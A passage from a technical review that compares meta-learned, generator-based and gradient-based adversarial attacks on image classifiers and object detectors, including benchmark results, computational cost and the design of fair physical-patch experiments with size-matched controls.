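All these methods assume that the training tasks resemble the one the attacker will face. The single-weight example shows what happens if they don't. With an inner rate of 0.25, one step halves the distance to the minimum. Suppose the training tasks had their minima between 3 and 5, and meta-learning produced a starting weight of 4.

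| Minimum of the new task | Loss after one step from the learned start (4) | Loss after one step from an untrained start (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| −4 | 16 | 4 |

On a sufficiently different task, the meta-learned initialization is worse than an untrained one. More adaptation steps would help, but they would also undo the reduction in steps that meta-learning is meant to provide.

Yuan and colleagues' results show that the benefit can vary widely between new models. MGAA with DIM succeeded on 62.7% of images against an unseen version of MobileNetV2, but its surrogates included another version of the same network. It succeeded on only 3.5% against the adversarially trained Inception v3, although its surrogates included the ordinary Inception v3 and two versions that had undergone a different form of adversarial training. A similar architecture was therefore not enough. Smoothing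 the gradient by combining MGAA with TI-DIM raised success against the adversarially trained model to 37.3%.

Changing the dataset reduced performance less in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*. In a targeted test, a gradient estimator trained on a different dataset succeeded 92% of the time and used 3,899 queries on average, compared with 93% and 3,667 queries for one trained on the victim model's own dataset. The small difference is encouraging, but both datasets, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, consist of small photographs of ordinary objects. The attack also receives the victim model's outputs throughout, which can correct a poor start, while a transfer attack has no such feedback.

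Researchers also typically train and test universal perturbations on the same classification task, as Hu, Zou and colleagues point out in *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning*. Success in such tests is little evidence that a perturbation will work on a classifier with different classes.

Printed attacks face a further mismatch between simulated and real physical conditions. Meta-Attack's training simulates distortions of colour and shape, but a phone's image processor also removes noise and sharp detail. Simulating a wide range of conditions doesn't guarantee a robust pattern. In the six-camera tests by Wei and colleagues, optimising over random camera settings brought no improvement.

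The few physical images that Meta-Attack uses for adaptation could help, because they carry the effects of a real printer and camera. But if the attacker prints and photographs them with equipment unlike the victim's, the generator will adapt to the wrong effects.

A convincing test would change the images, the classifier and the camera one at a time. It would also fine-tune an ordinarily trained generator on the same support images. The benefit of meta-learning is the difference between the two generators after adaptation, because even ordinary training provides a better start than random weights.

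### Whether an adapted attack still transfers

Wang and colleagues define transfer-based attacks as those that need no interaction with the victim model. By that definition, a meta-learned attack counts as transfer-based as long as it adapts using only surrogate models. The table shows which of the methods above meet this definition.

| Method | What the two loops adjust | What the attack uses from the victim | Transfer attack? |
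|---|---|---|---|
| MGAA, LLTA | One image's perturbation | Nothing | Yes |
| Meta-surrogate model | The surrogate's weights | Nothing | Yes |
| Adv-Makeup | The generator's weights | Nothing | Yes |
| MCG | The generator's weights | Answers to queries | No |
| Query-efficient meta attack | A gradient estimator | Answers to queries | No |
| Meta-Attack, adapted to the victim | The generator's weights | Its weights, if the survey's white-box label is right | No |

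An attacker might also adapt the generator to the victim's surroundings by photographing printed test patterns with the same kind of camera as the victim's, then fine-tuning against a surrogate model. Success would still count as transfer between models, because the attacker has never queried the victim model. But it would be weaker evidence that the attack survives an unfamiliar physical channel, because the generator has already seen images from that kind of camera.

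The distinction also determines which attack is a fair baseline. If the generator adapts using the victim's weights, the baseline is EOT run directly on the victim, which Athalye and colleagues showed can work well without meta-learning. The generator then has to be faster or need fewer photographs. If the generator adapts through queries, the baseline should receive the same number and kind of query responses.

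## Generators compared with gradient methods on digital images

Papers that introduce ordinary generators mostly compare them with other generators, though these need a fair baseline as much as meta-learned ones do. Nakka and Alahi argue that per-image attacks take a lot of computation and transfer poorly to victim models whose architecture differs greatly from the surrogate's, but they compare their own generator, NAT, only with four other generators (GAP, CDA, LTP and BIA). Their results show that NAT improves on earlier generators, but not whether it transfers better than a modern gradient attack.

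### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives both attacks the same surrogate weights, perturbation budget, images and victim models and, in a targeted test, the same target classes. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) compared two losses on targets of varying difficulty. When the target was the class ranked second for the original image, an attack using cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for one that simply raises the target's score. When the target was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%, so a test with only easy targets would have made cross-entropy look like the better loss even though it does worse on hard ones.

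Training data is harder to equalise. A generator learns from thousands of images, while I-FGSM needs only the image it is altering. Some per-image attacks also use other images. Admix blends a little of another image into the input before computing each gradient, and Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) mixes the surrogate's features for the adversarial example with its features for unaltered images. The practical solution is to give both kinds of attack the same data and report how much each one used.

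Computing requirements are similarly hard to compare because most of a generator's computation happens during training, before it is given the first test image. Step counts are also misleading, since one attack may compute a single gradient per step and another may compute dozens.

### Flat maxima

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, all run under the same settings. Its strongest gradient attacks do much more than add momentum, and they take two main approaches.

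One way to improve transfer is to look for flat maxima, where the surrogate's loss stays high when the image changes slightly. Suppose a victim's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted 0.3 units to one side. A sharp peak with the loss $5-50d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the top, drops from 5 on the surrogate to 0.5 on the victim. A flat peak with the loss $4-2d^2$ starts lower, at 4, but drops only to 3.82, so it transfers better.

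PGN (penalizing gradient norm) looks for flat peaks by subtracting the steepness of the surface from the loss. In simplified form, it maximises

$$J(x)-\lambda\,\|\nabla J(x)\|$$

The gradient of the second term involves second derivatives, which are expensive for a network with millions of weights. PGN estimates them by comparing gradients at two nearby points. If $g$ is the gradient at $x$ and $u$ is the same vector rescaled to length 1, a small step of size $h$ gives the update direction

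$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{h}\Big)\,g+\frac{\lambda}{h}\,\nabla J(x-hu)$$

If $\lambda$ is half of $h$, this is the average of the gradient at the current image and the gradient a short step downhill. The method therefore needs two gradients at each point instead of one. It also averages over several random points around the image.

MEF (maximin expected flatness) estimates which points near the image have the lowest loss and adjusts the image to raise the loss there. To save computation, it reuses gradients from the main update when it searches for those points.

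In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that random sampling around the image gives unstable directions, and that averaging them can lead the search to a flat area where the loss is lower than it could be. They instead take each new sample in the direction of the previous sample's gradient, at a random distance. The theory behind flatness is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues describe the link between flatness and transfer as a prevailing belief and examine its theoretical basis.

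### Transforming the input

The other approach is to transform the image before computing the gradient. Applying a transformation $t$, such as a rotation, to an image $x$ and passing the result to the surrogate $f$ amounts to using a slightly different classifier, $f(t(x))$. Averaging over many transformations therefore resembles averaging over LLTA's altered copies of one surrogate. The calculation is the same as in EOT, but here the transformations stand in for unseen models.

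DIM was the first of these attacks. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, 2024) introduced L2T, which learns at each step which combination of transformations to apply. OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimization) combines transformation operators with random perturbations of the adversarial example and averages the resulting gradients.

### Untargeted results

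Wang and colleagues tested on 1,000 photographs from a standard ImageNet-compatible set, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Untargeted gradient attacks took 10 steps of 1.6/255, and the default surrogate was ResNet-50. The 13 victim models were four convolutional networks (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception v3), four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences.

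The published averages cover all 13 columns, so they combine success on the surrogate, transfer to ordinary models and success against defences. The table shows the seven undefended models other than ResNet-50 separately. GE-AdvGAN is a variant of AdvGAN that edits the gradients used to train its generator.

| Attack | Type | Published average, 13 models | Seven other undefended models | Three convolutional | Visformer and Swin | ViT and PiT |
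|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | Generator | 75.1% | 87.5% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 61.6% |
| CDTP | Generator | 69.6% | 76.7% | 97.8% | 80.2% | 41.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 52.2% | 50.7% | 86.7% | 32.4% | 15.1% |
| MI-FGSM | Per-image | 38.3% | 34.3% | 49.6% | 27.2% | 18.5% |
| PGN | Per-image | 70.6% | 75.7% | 86.8% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| MEF | Per-image | 77.5% | 86.7% | 93.6% | 88.5% | 74.6% |
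| L2T | Per-image | 76.4% | 85.5% | 93.3% | 87.2% | 71.9% |
| OPS | Per-image | 91.2% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 93.0% |

LTP has a lower published average than MEF and L2T but a slightly higher average than both on the seven undefended models. The order changes because of the defences, against which LTP averages 52.7%, compared with 60.3% for MEF and 59.2% for L2T. The surrogate column has almost no effect on the order, because all three attacks succeed on ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time. LTP's lead of 0.8 points over MEF on the undefended models is too small to establish an order, since the sampling error of a single rate near 87% on 1,000 images is about one point.

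Whether generated perturbations transfer better than gradient perturbations depends mostly on the age of the gradient attack in the comparison. LTP's success rate on the seven models is more than twice that of MI-FGSM, an older gradient attack, and even GE-AdvGAN's is 16 points higher than MI-FGSM's. Of the newer gradient attacks, PGN does about as well as the generator CDTP, and OPS beats every generator.

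LTP does better than MEF on two of the four transformers and worse on the other two. It fools Visformer on 98.4% of images and Swin on 94.1%, compared with 88.7% and 88.3% for MEF. On PiT it reaches 69.7% and on the plain ViT 53.5%, while MEF reaches 80.8% and 68.4%. Visformer combines convolution with the attention layers of a transformer, and Swin restricts attention to small neighbourhoods, so both process local texture somewhat like a convolutional network. This fits the explanation that middle-layer generators work mainly through texture, but the pattern covers only four models, which also differ in size and training.

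DSVA instead trains its generator against two vision transformers that learned without labels. It fools the plain ViT 56.3% of the time, slightly more often than LTP, but does much worse than LTP on PiT, Visformer and Swin. Its average fooling rate over the seven models is 68.9%. Using a transformer as the surrogate evidently isn't enough to make attacks transfer broadly between transformers.

Instead of training a generator, DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of real images, then attacks it image by image. It averages 88.2% on the same seven models, about the same as LTP. An attacker with training data and computing time can therefore do about as well without a generator.

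### Which surrogate the generators had

Wang and colleagues do not name the surrogate in the benchmark's tables for generator attacks, although they specify ResNet-50 in most of the tables for per-image attacks. They state that ResNet-50 is the default unless they specify otherwise, but the results give reason to doubt this for the generators. An attack usually works best on its own surrogate, yet GE-AdvGAN fools ResNet-50 on 68.1% of images and VGG-16 on 90.1%. DSVA requires transformers by design, so at least one of the listed generators had a different surrogate.

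In the targeted tests, TTP succeeds on 71.1% of images against ResNet-50. In the original TTP paper, a generator trained against ResNet-50 reached 81.6% on DenseNet-121, which it had not trained against. It would be strange for TTP to succeed less often on its surrogate than on an unseen model, even allowing for different images and targets.

A difference in network weights may explain this result. The torchvision library has replaced its ResNet-50 weights with ones trained using stronger data augmentation, and Wang and colleagues recommend the new set. The pretrained generators that Naseer, Khan and colleagues released for TTP are each tied to the particular network they learned from. If the benchmark ran older generators like these against the newer ResNet-50, they were attacking a network they had not learned from, and their "ResNet-50" result would be a transfer result. The per-image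 attacks would have used the newer network as their surrogate, so the generators and the per-image attacks would have relied on gradients from different networks.

This is only an inference, and checking the benchmark's public code should settle it. Until then, differences of a few points between generators and per-image attacks mean little. The large gap between OPS and LTP on ViT and PiT is less likely to disappear, but its size could change.

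Wang and colleagues also advise against comparing attacks across categories, because methods from different categories can be combined. GE-AdvGAN, for example, uses an input transformation to train its generator. A researcher testing whether a new loss helps should keep everything else unchanged. But someone choosing between a trained generator and a per-image attack still needs the cross-category comparison, and the benchmark is the broadest available, though its figures should be treated as approximate.

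### Targeted results

The benchmark ran targeted gradient attacks for 300 steps. The Everywhere attack in the table divides the image into small regions and adds evidence for the target class to each, because different models may rely on different parts of an image. The Logit attack maximises the target class's score, or logit.

| Attack | Type | Published average, 13 models | Seven other undefended models | Three convolutional | Visformer and Swin | ViT and PiT |
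|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D | Generator | 46.8% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 68.5% | 34.2% |
| TTP | Generator | 29.9% | 36.6% | 52.3% | 39.2% | 10.3% |
| Logit | Per-image | 14.8% | 14.6% | 19.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| CFM | Per-image | 37.7% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 54.9% | 29.9% |
| Everywhere | Per-image | 41.3% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 34.5% |
| OPS | Per-image | 37.7% | 23.7% | 24.3% | 29.6% | 16.9% |
| L2T | Per-image | 56.6% | 77.6% | 82.8% | 89.0% | 58.4% |

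OPS and CFM have the same published average, but CFM transfers to undefended models twice as often. Much of the OPS average comes from its results against the defences, where CFM almost always fails except against one. OPS ranks first in the untargeted tests but well below M3D in these targeted tests, and even on the surrogate it reaches its target on only 84.4% of images. An attack that reliably causes misclassification may therefore be poor at producing a chosen class.

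M3D beats the per-image attacks designed for targeted use, including Everywhere, but L2T beats M3D by about 16 points. The L2T result needs replication. The review's text calls Everywhere the best method, whereas its table gives L2T a higher rate on every undefended model. The text may be referring only to attacks designed for targeted use. L2T's margin over similar attacks is also surprising. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, was only 2.4 points behind L2T in the untargeted averages, but in the targeted test it averages 27.0% on the seven models, about a third of L2T's rate.

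An attack can always succeed on the surrogate model and still rarely transfer to others. The SU attack, from *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), optimises the whole image and a random crop together so that their features agree. It hits its target every time on ResNet-50, the surrogate, but 5.4% of the time on the seven other models.

### Did earlier tests stop gradient attacks too soon?

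The dispute about targeted attacks began with reports that generators far outperformed iterative attacks. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), who introduced TTP, report that a generator trained against VGG-19 made WideResNet classify 32.63% of ImageNet images as the target class. They say this is 16 times the success rate of an iterative attack run on each image, which implies a rate of about 2% for the iterative attack.

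Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers had underestimated simple gradient attacks. Researchers typically ran targeted transfer attacks for 20 steps or fewer, a limit carried over from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Zhao and colleagues combined momentum with random resizing and gradient smoothing, and measured the success rate after 20, 100 and 300 steps. The table shows results for adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and tested on DenseNet-121. Po+Trip is an earlier loss designed for targeted attacks.

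| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The three losses perform almost equally after 20 steps, but after 300 the best is 30 points ahead of the worst. Stopping early can reverse their order. With several surrogate models and a victim model of similar design, Po+Trip led cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

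More steps do not make every attack transfer well. The Logit attack's success rate from VGG-16 to Inception v3 rose only from 0.2% to 0.9%. Random resizing also mattered, since momentum or gradient smoothing alone made little difference to the poor transfer.

Zhao and colleagues explain the advantage of the Logit attack by the size of its gradient. If $z_t$ is the target's score and $p_t$ its probability, the two losses have the gradients

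$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_t}=-1$$

Once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.98, the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to 0.02, while the other gradient is still 1. This explanation is incomplete, because momentum divides each gradient by its own size and the sign function then discards the size. The shrinking matters only when the gradient becomes so small that rounding errors distort it.

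The gradient's direction probably matters more. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.98 and the other two classes have 0.015 and 0.005. A cross-entropy step pushes the three scores by amounts proportional to +1, −0.75 and −0.25, so much of the step lowers the scores of competing classes on the surrogate, and another model may have different competing classes. The Logit attack only raises the target's score. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the widely used C&W loss, which compares the target with its strongest competitor, also did consistently worse. This fits the same explanation, though such a loss may also stop improving the image once the target has the highest score.

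Ignoring the logits of competing classes can make a targeted attack less effective. In the February 2026 benchmark, the Logit attack, which ignores them, reaches its target for only 57.2% of images on its own surrogate and 22.8% on VGG-16. Zhao and colleagues reported 62.7% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. The newer ResNet-50 weights are a plausible reason for the drop.

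### TTP against the Logit attack

In the final version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues compared the Logit attack with TTP on ten target classes. Both used the same surrogate, either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different depths. TTP also had its training images.

| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
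|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate and the usual budget of 16, TTP outperforms the Logit attack by 4 to 6 points, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that the simple attack outperforms the resource-intensive ones. The Logit attack is clearly better with four surrogates, and better by a wide margin when the budget is halved. None of these columns supports a 16-fold advantage for generators.

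Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP learns recognisable features of the target class from its training images even with one surrogate model, so adding more surrogates helps it less. They also expected it to perform worse with a smaller perturbation budget, because producing these features requires large changes to the image. The results are consistent with both explanations but don't prove them.

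They then tested adversarial examples made on four different architectures against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service that returns up to ten labels per image. Over 100 images, the target appeared anywhere among the returned labels 18% of the time with the Logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. With either loss, the true label was missing 51% of the time. They did not include TTP in this test.

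Later generators, including M3D and TTAA, used stronger training objectives. TTAA, introduced in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2023), matches both the labels and the features of the target class. The paper reports 95.13% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, where TTP had reached 45.8%. If the test conditions are comparable, generators can transfer well from weak surrogates, contrary to the earlier criticism. Settling the original dispute would still require running a gradient attack to convergence on the same images and targets.

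In the benchmark, M3D beats the Logit attack, CFM and Everywhere. The Logit attack and its successors were given enough steps for the comparison, at 300 each. However, M3D's surrogate is still uncertain, and L2T has a higher success rate than M3D.

### How many images repay the training

Most papers call per-image attacks slow without saying at what point a generator becomes cheaper. A rough estimate counts gradient computations through the surrogate. If training passes $E$ times over $N$ images, and a per-image attack takes $T$ steps with $k$ gradients each, then training costs as much as attacking

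$$n=\frac{N\,E}{T\,k}$$

images one by one. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so a single pass over it requires as many gradients as ten-step attacks on 128,000 images.

| Per-image attack | Images attacked for the cost of one training pass |
|---|---|
| 10 steps, 1 gradient per step | 128,000 |
| 10 steps, 20 gradients per step | 6,400 |
| 300 steps, 1 gradient per step | about 4,270 |
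| 300 steps, 5 gradients per step | about 850 |

The second and fourth rows matter because the attacks that transfer best tend to compute several gradients per step. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* reports five or more forward passes per step for Admix and two similar attacks, and two for SU. A ten-step PGN attack therefore takes far more computation than a ten-step MI-FGSM attack. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report this computation, but their benchmark ranks attacks by success rate alone.

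The estimate leaves out the generator's own computation during training, so it understates the computation generators need. On the other hand, LTP and NAT run the surrogate only as far as a middle layer, so each of their gradients takes less computation than a full one. Training also needn't cover all of ImageNet, since Nakka and Salzmann found that transfer levelled off at about 5,000 images. Twenty passes over 5,000 images take 100,000 gradients, as many as ten-step attacks on 10,000 images or 300-step attacks on about 330.

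Searching for a good generator can take much more computation than training one. NAT's 512 trial generators add up to about 16 full passes over ImageNet if each sees its 3.12% subset once, and fully training the best 40 adds at least 40 more. The computation for those 56 passes would be enough to run ten-step attacks on roughly 7.2 million images. An attacker who fully trains only the top-ranked generator needs about 17 passes, equivalent to ten-step attacks on 2.2 million images.

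Zhao and colleagues needed about three seconds per image to run 300 steps on a single graphics processor from 2016. At that rate, testing a classifier on 1,000 images would take about 50 minutes. A trained generator produces the same number in seconds, which matters if images arrive continuously or if each one needs an immediate answer.

For targeted attacks, the number of target classes can determine whether a generator or a per-image attack takes less computation. If each of TTP's single-class generators took one pass over ImageNet, covering all 1,000 classes would take as much computation as 300-step attacks on about 4.27 million images, while a per-image attack can switch to another class with no extra computation. Fang, Kong and colleagues acknowledge this burden in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. Earlier work trained single generators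 for many classes, but gave them only the label of the target class. The generator in Fang and Kong's paper also receives a description of the class from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, which gives it more information about what the target looks like.

Gradient attacks can also produce reusable perturbations. Zhao and colleagues ran the Logit attack for 300 steps on a plain grey image and added the resulting pattern to 1,000 photographs. Averaged over all ImageNet classes as targets, VGG-16 classified 65.9% of the photographs as the target class, and ResNet-50 classified 22.8% that way. Each pattern was tested on the network that supplied its gradients, so these rates don't measure transfer. But each pattern required only 300 gradient computations and no training data, and applying it to a new photograph takes a single addition.

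## Generators compared with gradient methods on physical objects

A trained generator's clearest advantage on digital images is speed. Speed matters little for physical attacks, because the attacker prints one pattern to work in every photograph and can spend hours optimising it first. The case for using generators in physical attacks therefore depends on whether their patterns work better than directly optimised ones after being printed and photographed.

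To compare generators with gradient methods on physical objects, an experimenter would print both kinds of pattern at the same size on the same printer and attach them to the same place on the same objects. The experimenter would then photograph the objects at the same distances and under the same lighting, and test the same victim models on the photographs. Both methods would also need to use the same surrogate models and simulated distortions during optimisation.

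The experiment also needs an unoptimised pattern with the same printed area as a control, because covering part of an object can stop a model from recognising it, whatever the pattern.

### What a size-matched control measures

Suppose a detector finds a person in 90% of photographs without a patch, 65% with a plain patch and 50% with an adversarial patch of the same size. The adversarial patch lowers detection by 40 percentage points, but the plain one lowers it by 25, so the optimised pattern accounts for only 15.

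If a generator's patch lowered detection to 44% in the same test, it would beat the other adversarial patch by 6 points with or without a control, but its relative lead would depend on the control. The generator's patch would be 15% stronger measured from the unpatched photographs (a drop of 46 points against 40) and 40% stronger measured from the control (21 against 15). The control matters even more in comparisons between separate studies, because they use patches of different sizes.

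When an attack uses a dog picture optimised through a GAN, an ordinary dog picture from the same GAN is a better control than a plain square, because it would separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of showing the detector a dog.

The number of photographs matters too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each patch needs about

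$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent photographs. Telling 50% from 65% takes about 170 for each patch. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so they add much less information than their number suggests.

### How much an unoptimised pattern explains

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera directly optimised the colours of a 2-metre decal for vehicle roofs, seen by a drone from almost directly overhead. Their surrogates were a detector and a segmentation model, which labels every pixel in an image. They reported a size-matched control for every simulated attack.

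The table gives the share of vehicles that each victim model failed to detect, counting only those it detected when they had no decal. The control is the ordinary cargo marking on which the decal's design is based.

| Victim | Type | Optimised decal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (surrogate) | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmentation from a text prompt | 43.3% | 32.6% |
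| RetinaNet (surrogate) | Detector | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| FCOS | Detector | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 4.1% | 3.7% |

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that an object's presence alone explains between half and nine tenths of the attack's success on detectors. For Faster R-CNN it explains just over a third, but the optimised pattern added less than 2 points on every detector in the table. DeepLabv3's high attack success rate also calls for caution, because the model found only 27% of the vehicles before the attack.

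The decal's measured effect depends on the control. On SegFormer-B0, a grey square the same size as the decal made the model lose 8.2% of vehicles, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking. The optimised decal raised that loss by almost 13 percentage points over the marking but only 4.5 over the square. But the grey square improved the segmentation of a box truck in 96% of views, probably because the model had missed much of the truck's featureless body.

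In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) directly optimised patches against YOLOv3. They placed the patches on a vehicle's roof, in three strips around it or in two strips beside it, and used random patterns as controls in their digital tests. The table shows the detector's mean average precision, which was 56.2% without a patch.

| Placement | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Share of the drop that the random pattern also causes |
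|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Three strips | 27.3% | 7.5% | 59% |
| Two strips | 39.7% | 10.9% | 37% |

They attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but the average precision results support this only for the two strips. Their preferred measure, the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains an object), supports the claim better. The optimised roof patch reduced this score by 72.6%, compared with 29.1% for the random patch.

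The two measures also give conflicting results for training with simulated rain, fog and snow. Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness scores that this training doesn't help, but the weather-trained patches lowered average precision further in all six comparisons. The result of a test of generators could also depend on the measure, so the experimenter should choose the measure in advance.

### GAN-made and direct patches in digital tests

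Two studies from April 2026 compared the dog-patch method of Hu and colleagues with directly optimised patches, but only on digital images. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GAN-made patch was weaker than AdvPatch on all eight detectors. YOLOv3's average precision was 34.9% with the GAN-made patch and 13.9% with AdvPatch. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 42.5% and 39.4%.

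The paper's own attack, TriPatch, optimises pixels directly. It lowers the detector's confidence, shifts its boxes away from the person and disrupts the step that removes overlapping boxes. It was stronger than all the other patches in the comparison. Despite the paper's title, the comparison doesn't measure transfer for TriPatch, since its scores are identical to those of patches tested on the detector they were trained on. The comparison also lacks a plain control.

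*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes controls. Its method optimises a patch, AdvAD, directly against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, continually adjusting the weight given to each detector. SSD is the fairest test of transfer because AdvAD was not trained on it. On the COCO photographs, SSD's mean average precision was 52.1% with a white patch, 45.7% with a patch labelled NPAP, 37.5% with AdvPatch and 32.1% with AdvAD.

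NPAP is apparently the same method that produced the dog patch. It adds 6.4 points over the white patch, while AdvPatch adds 14.6 and AdvAD adds 20.0. Using a grey control, which scored 56.9%, as the baseline would raise each figure by 4.8 points. The comparison still doesn't isolate the GAN's effect, because NPAP and AdvPatch were trained on different YOLO versions and AdvAD used two surrogate models.

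These results are consistent with Hu and colleagues' own finding that making a patch look natural weakens it on digital images. A weaker patch could still lose less of its strength when printed, but neither study tested this.

### Differences that could pass for a generator's advantage

A GAN trained on dogs tends to use the colours of dogs, and colours alone can change an attack's strength. Shrestha and colleagues optimised decals with three palettes that had the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation, but randomly chosen hues. The decals succeeded on 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of vehicles. Repeated runs with the same colours typically differed by about 2 percentage points, so hue probably explains much of the gap, although Shrestha and colleagues optimised each of these three palettes only once.

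Printers also limit colour. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which reduced average saturation by 46%. They then optimised one decal with the measured colours and another with evenly spaced digital colours, with all other settings the same. Over three runs each, the measured colours raised average attack success on DeepLabv3 from 65.5% to 77.5% but lowered it on CLIPSeg from 55.3% to 43.4%. Restricting a pattern can therefore help against one model and hurt against another even when no generator is used. A fair comparison of generators and gradient methods would give both the same measured colours.

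Distance can matter more than any of these choices. In simulated views from nearly overhead, the decal succeeded against SegFormer-B0 on 69.1% of vehicles at 19 to 30 metres but 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. If an experimenter photographed one pattern mostly at close range, that pattern would look far stronger.

Success also depends heavily on how many scenes a pattern must work in. When each of the 24 test images had its own decal, optimised under the printing constraints, the attack succeeded in all of them. A single decal used for every vehicle succeeded in 41.7%. The single-image decals faced no simulated distortions, so their 100% success rate is an upper limit rather than a physical result. A generator trained over many scenes should be compared with a direct attack that is also optimised over many scenes.

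Finally, a baseline can do worse in a comparison because its optimisation failed. When Shrestha and colleagues attacked UPerNet-Swin-T, a transformer-based segmentation model, the decal succeeded only 0.5% of the time, about the same as the control. The training loss had risen instead of falling. After they changed the attack loss and the way the optimiser chose colours, success rose to 5.9%, so the first result had overstated the architecture's resistance.

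### What survived printing

In *AdvScene* (May 2026), Yuan and Zhang also photographed printed patches. They are not the Yuan and Zhang who developed MGAA. All five studies from 2026 optimised their patterns directly. The table lists their physical tests.

| Study | Task | Printed test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Hide a person | 24 cm patch, 0.5 to 1.5 m, three angles, 20 trials per setting | Success rates shown only in a chart |
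| Zhu and colleagues | Hide vehicles and people | Photographs indoors and outdoors | Examples without rates |
| Yuan and Zhang | Cause a chosen label | Seven objects, about 305 photographs each | 45.3% success |
| Woo and Lee | Hide a vehicle | Full-size vehicles from about 40 m and 60 m | Objectness cut to between 20% and 75% of its clean value |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Hide a vehicle | Two model vehicles, 21 pairs of photographs in the simulated altitude range | No successes |

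None of them reports photographs of a plain printed patch. For Woo and Lee's roof patch, the digital control gives a rough idea of how much a plain patch would lower the score. The random pattern reduced objectness by 29%, which would leave about 71% of the clean score. The printed roof patch left only 20% to 34% in a side street, so the optimised pattern probably caused most of that drop. In a car park, one vehicle kept 75% of its score, a drop that the mere presence of a patch could explain.

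Printing also reversed which of their designs worked better. On digital images, the strips around the vehicle reduced objectness by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for the roof patch. When printed, the strips left 43% and 75% of the objectness score in two tests. The digital and printed measures differ slightly, since one averages the reduction for each detection and the other divides average scores, but that can't explain such a large change. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors matter more for the strips, while a roof patch always moves with the vehicle.

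The table with these physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues of aerial attacks, so the measurements may not be new. They come from 7,351 video frames, which is less than five minutes of footage at 25 frames per second.

Shrestha and colleagues' zero says less than it seems to. They stuck small printed decals on die-cast models and photographed them from close up, because shrinking an object and its distance by the same factor leaves its size in the image unchanged. With no successes in 21 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

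$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 0.133$$

The simulation gave a success rate of 12.1% for similar views, which is below the upper limit. If the prints had the same rate, 21 trials would produce no successes about 7% of the time. The limit is also too low because the photographs came from only seven camera positions. If all the pairs from each position succeeded or failed together, there would be only seven independent trials and the limit would rise to 35%.

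This calculation excludes three other pairs because the camera was closer than in any simulated view. The detector found the clean vehicle in two of those pairs, and the decal hid it in one. This fits the strong effect of distance in simulation, but one success is not enough to estimate a success rate.

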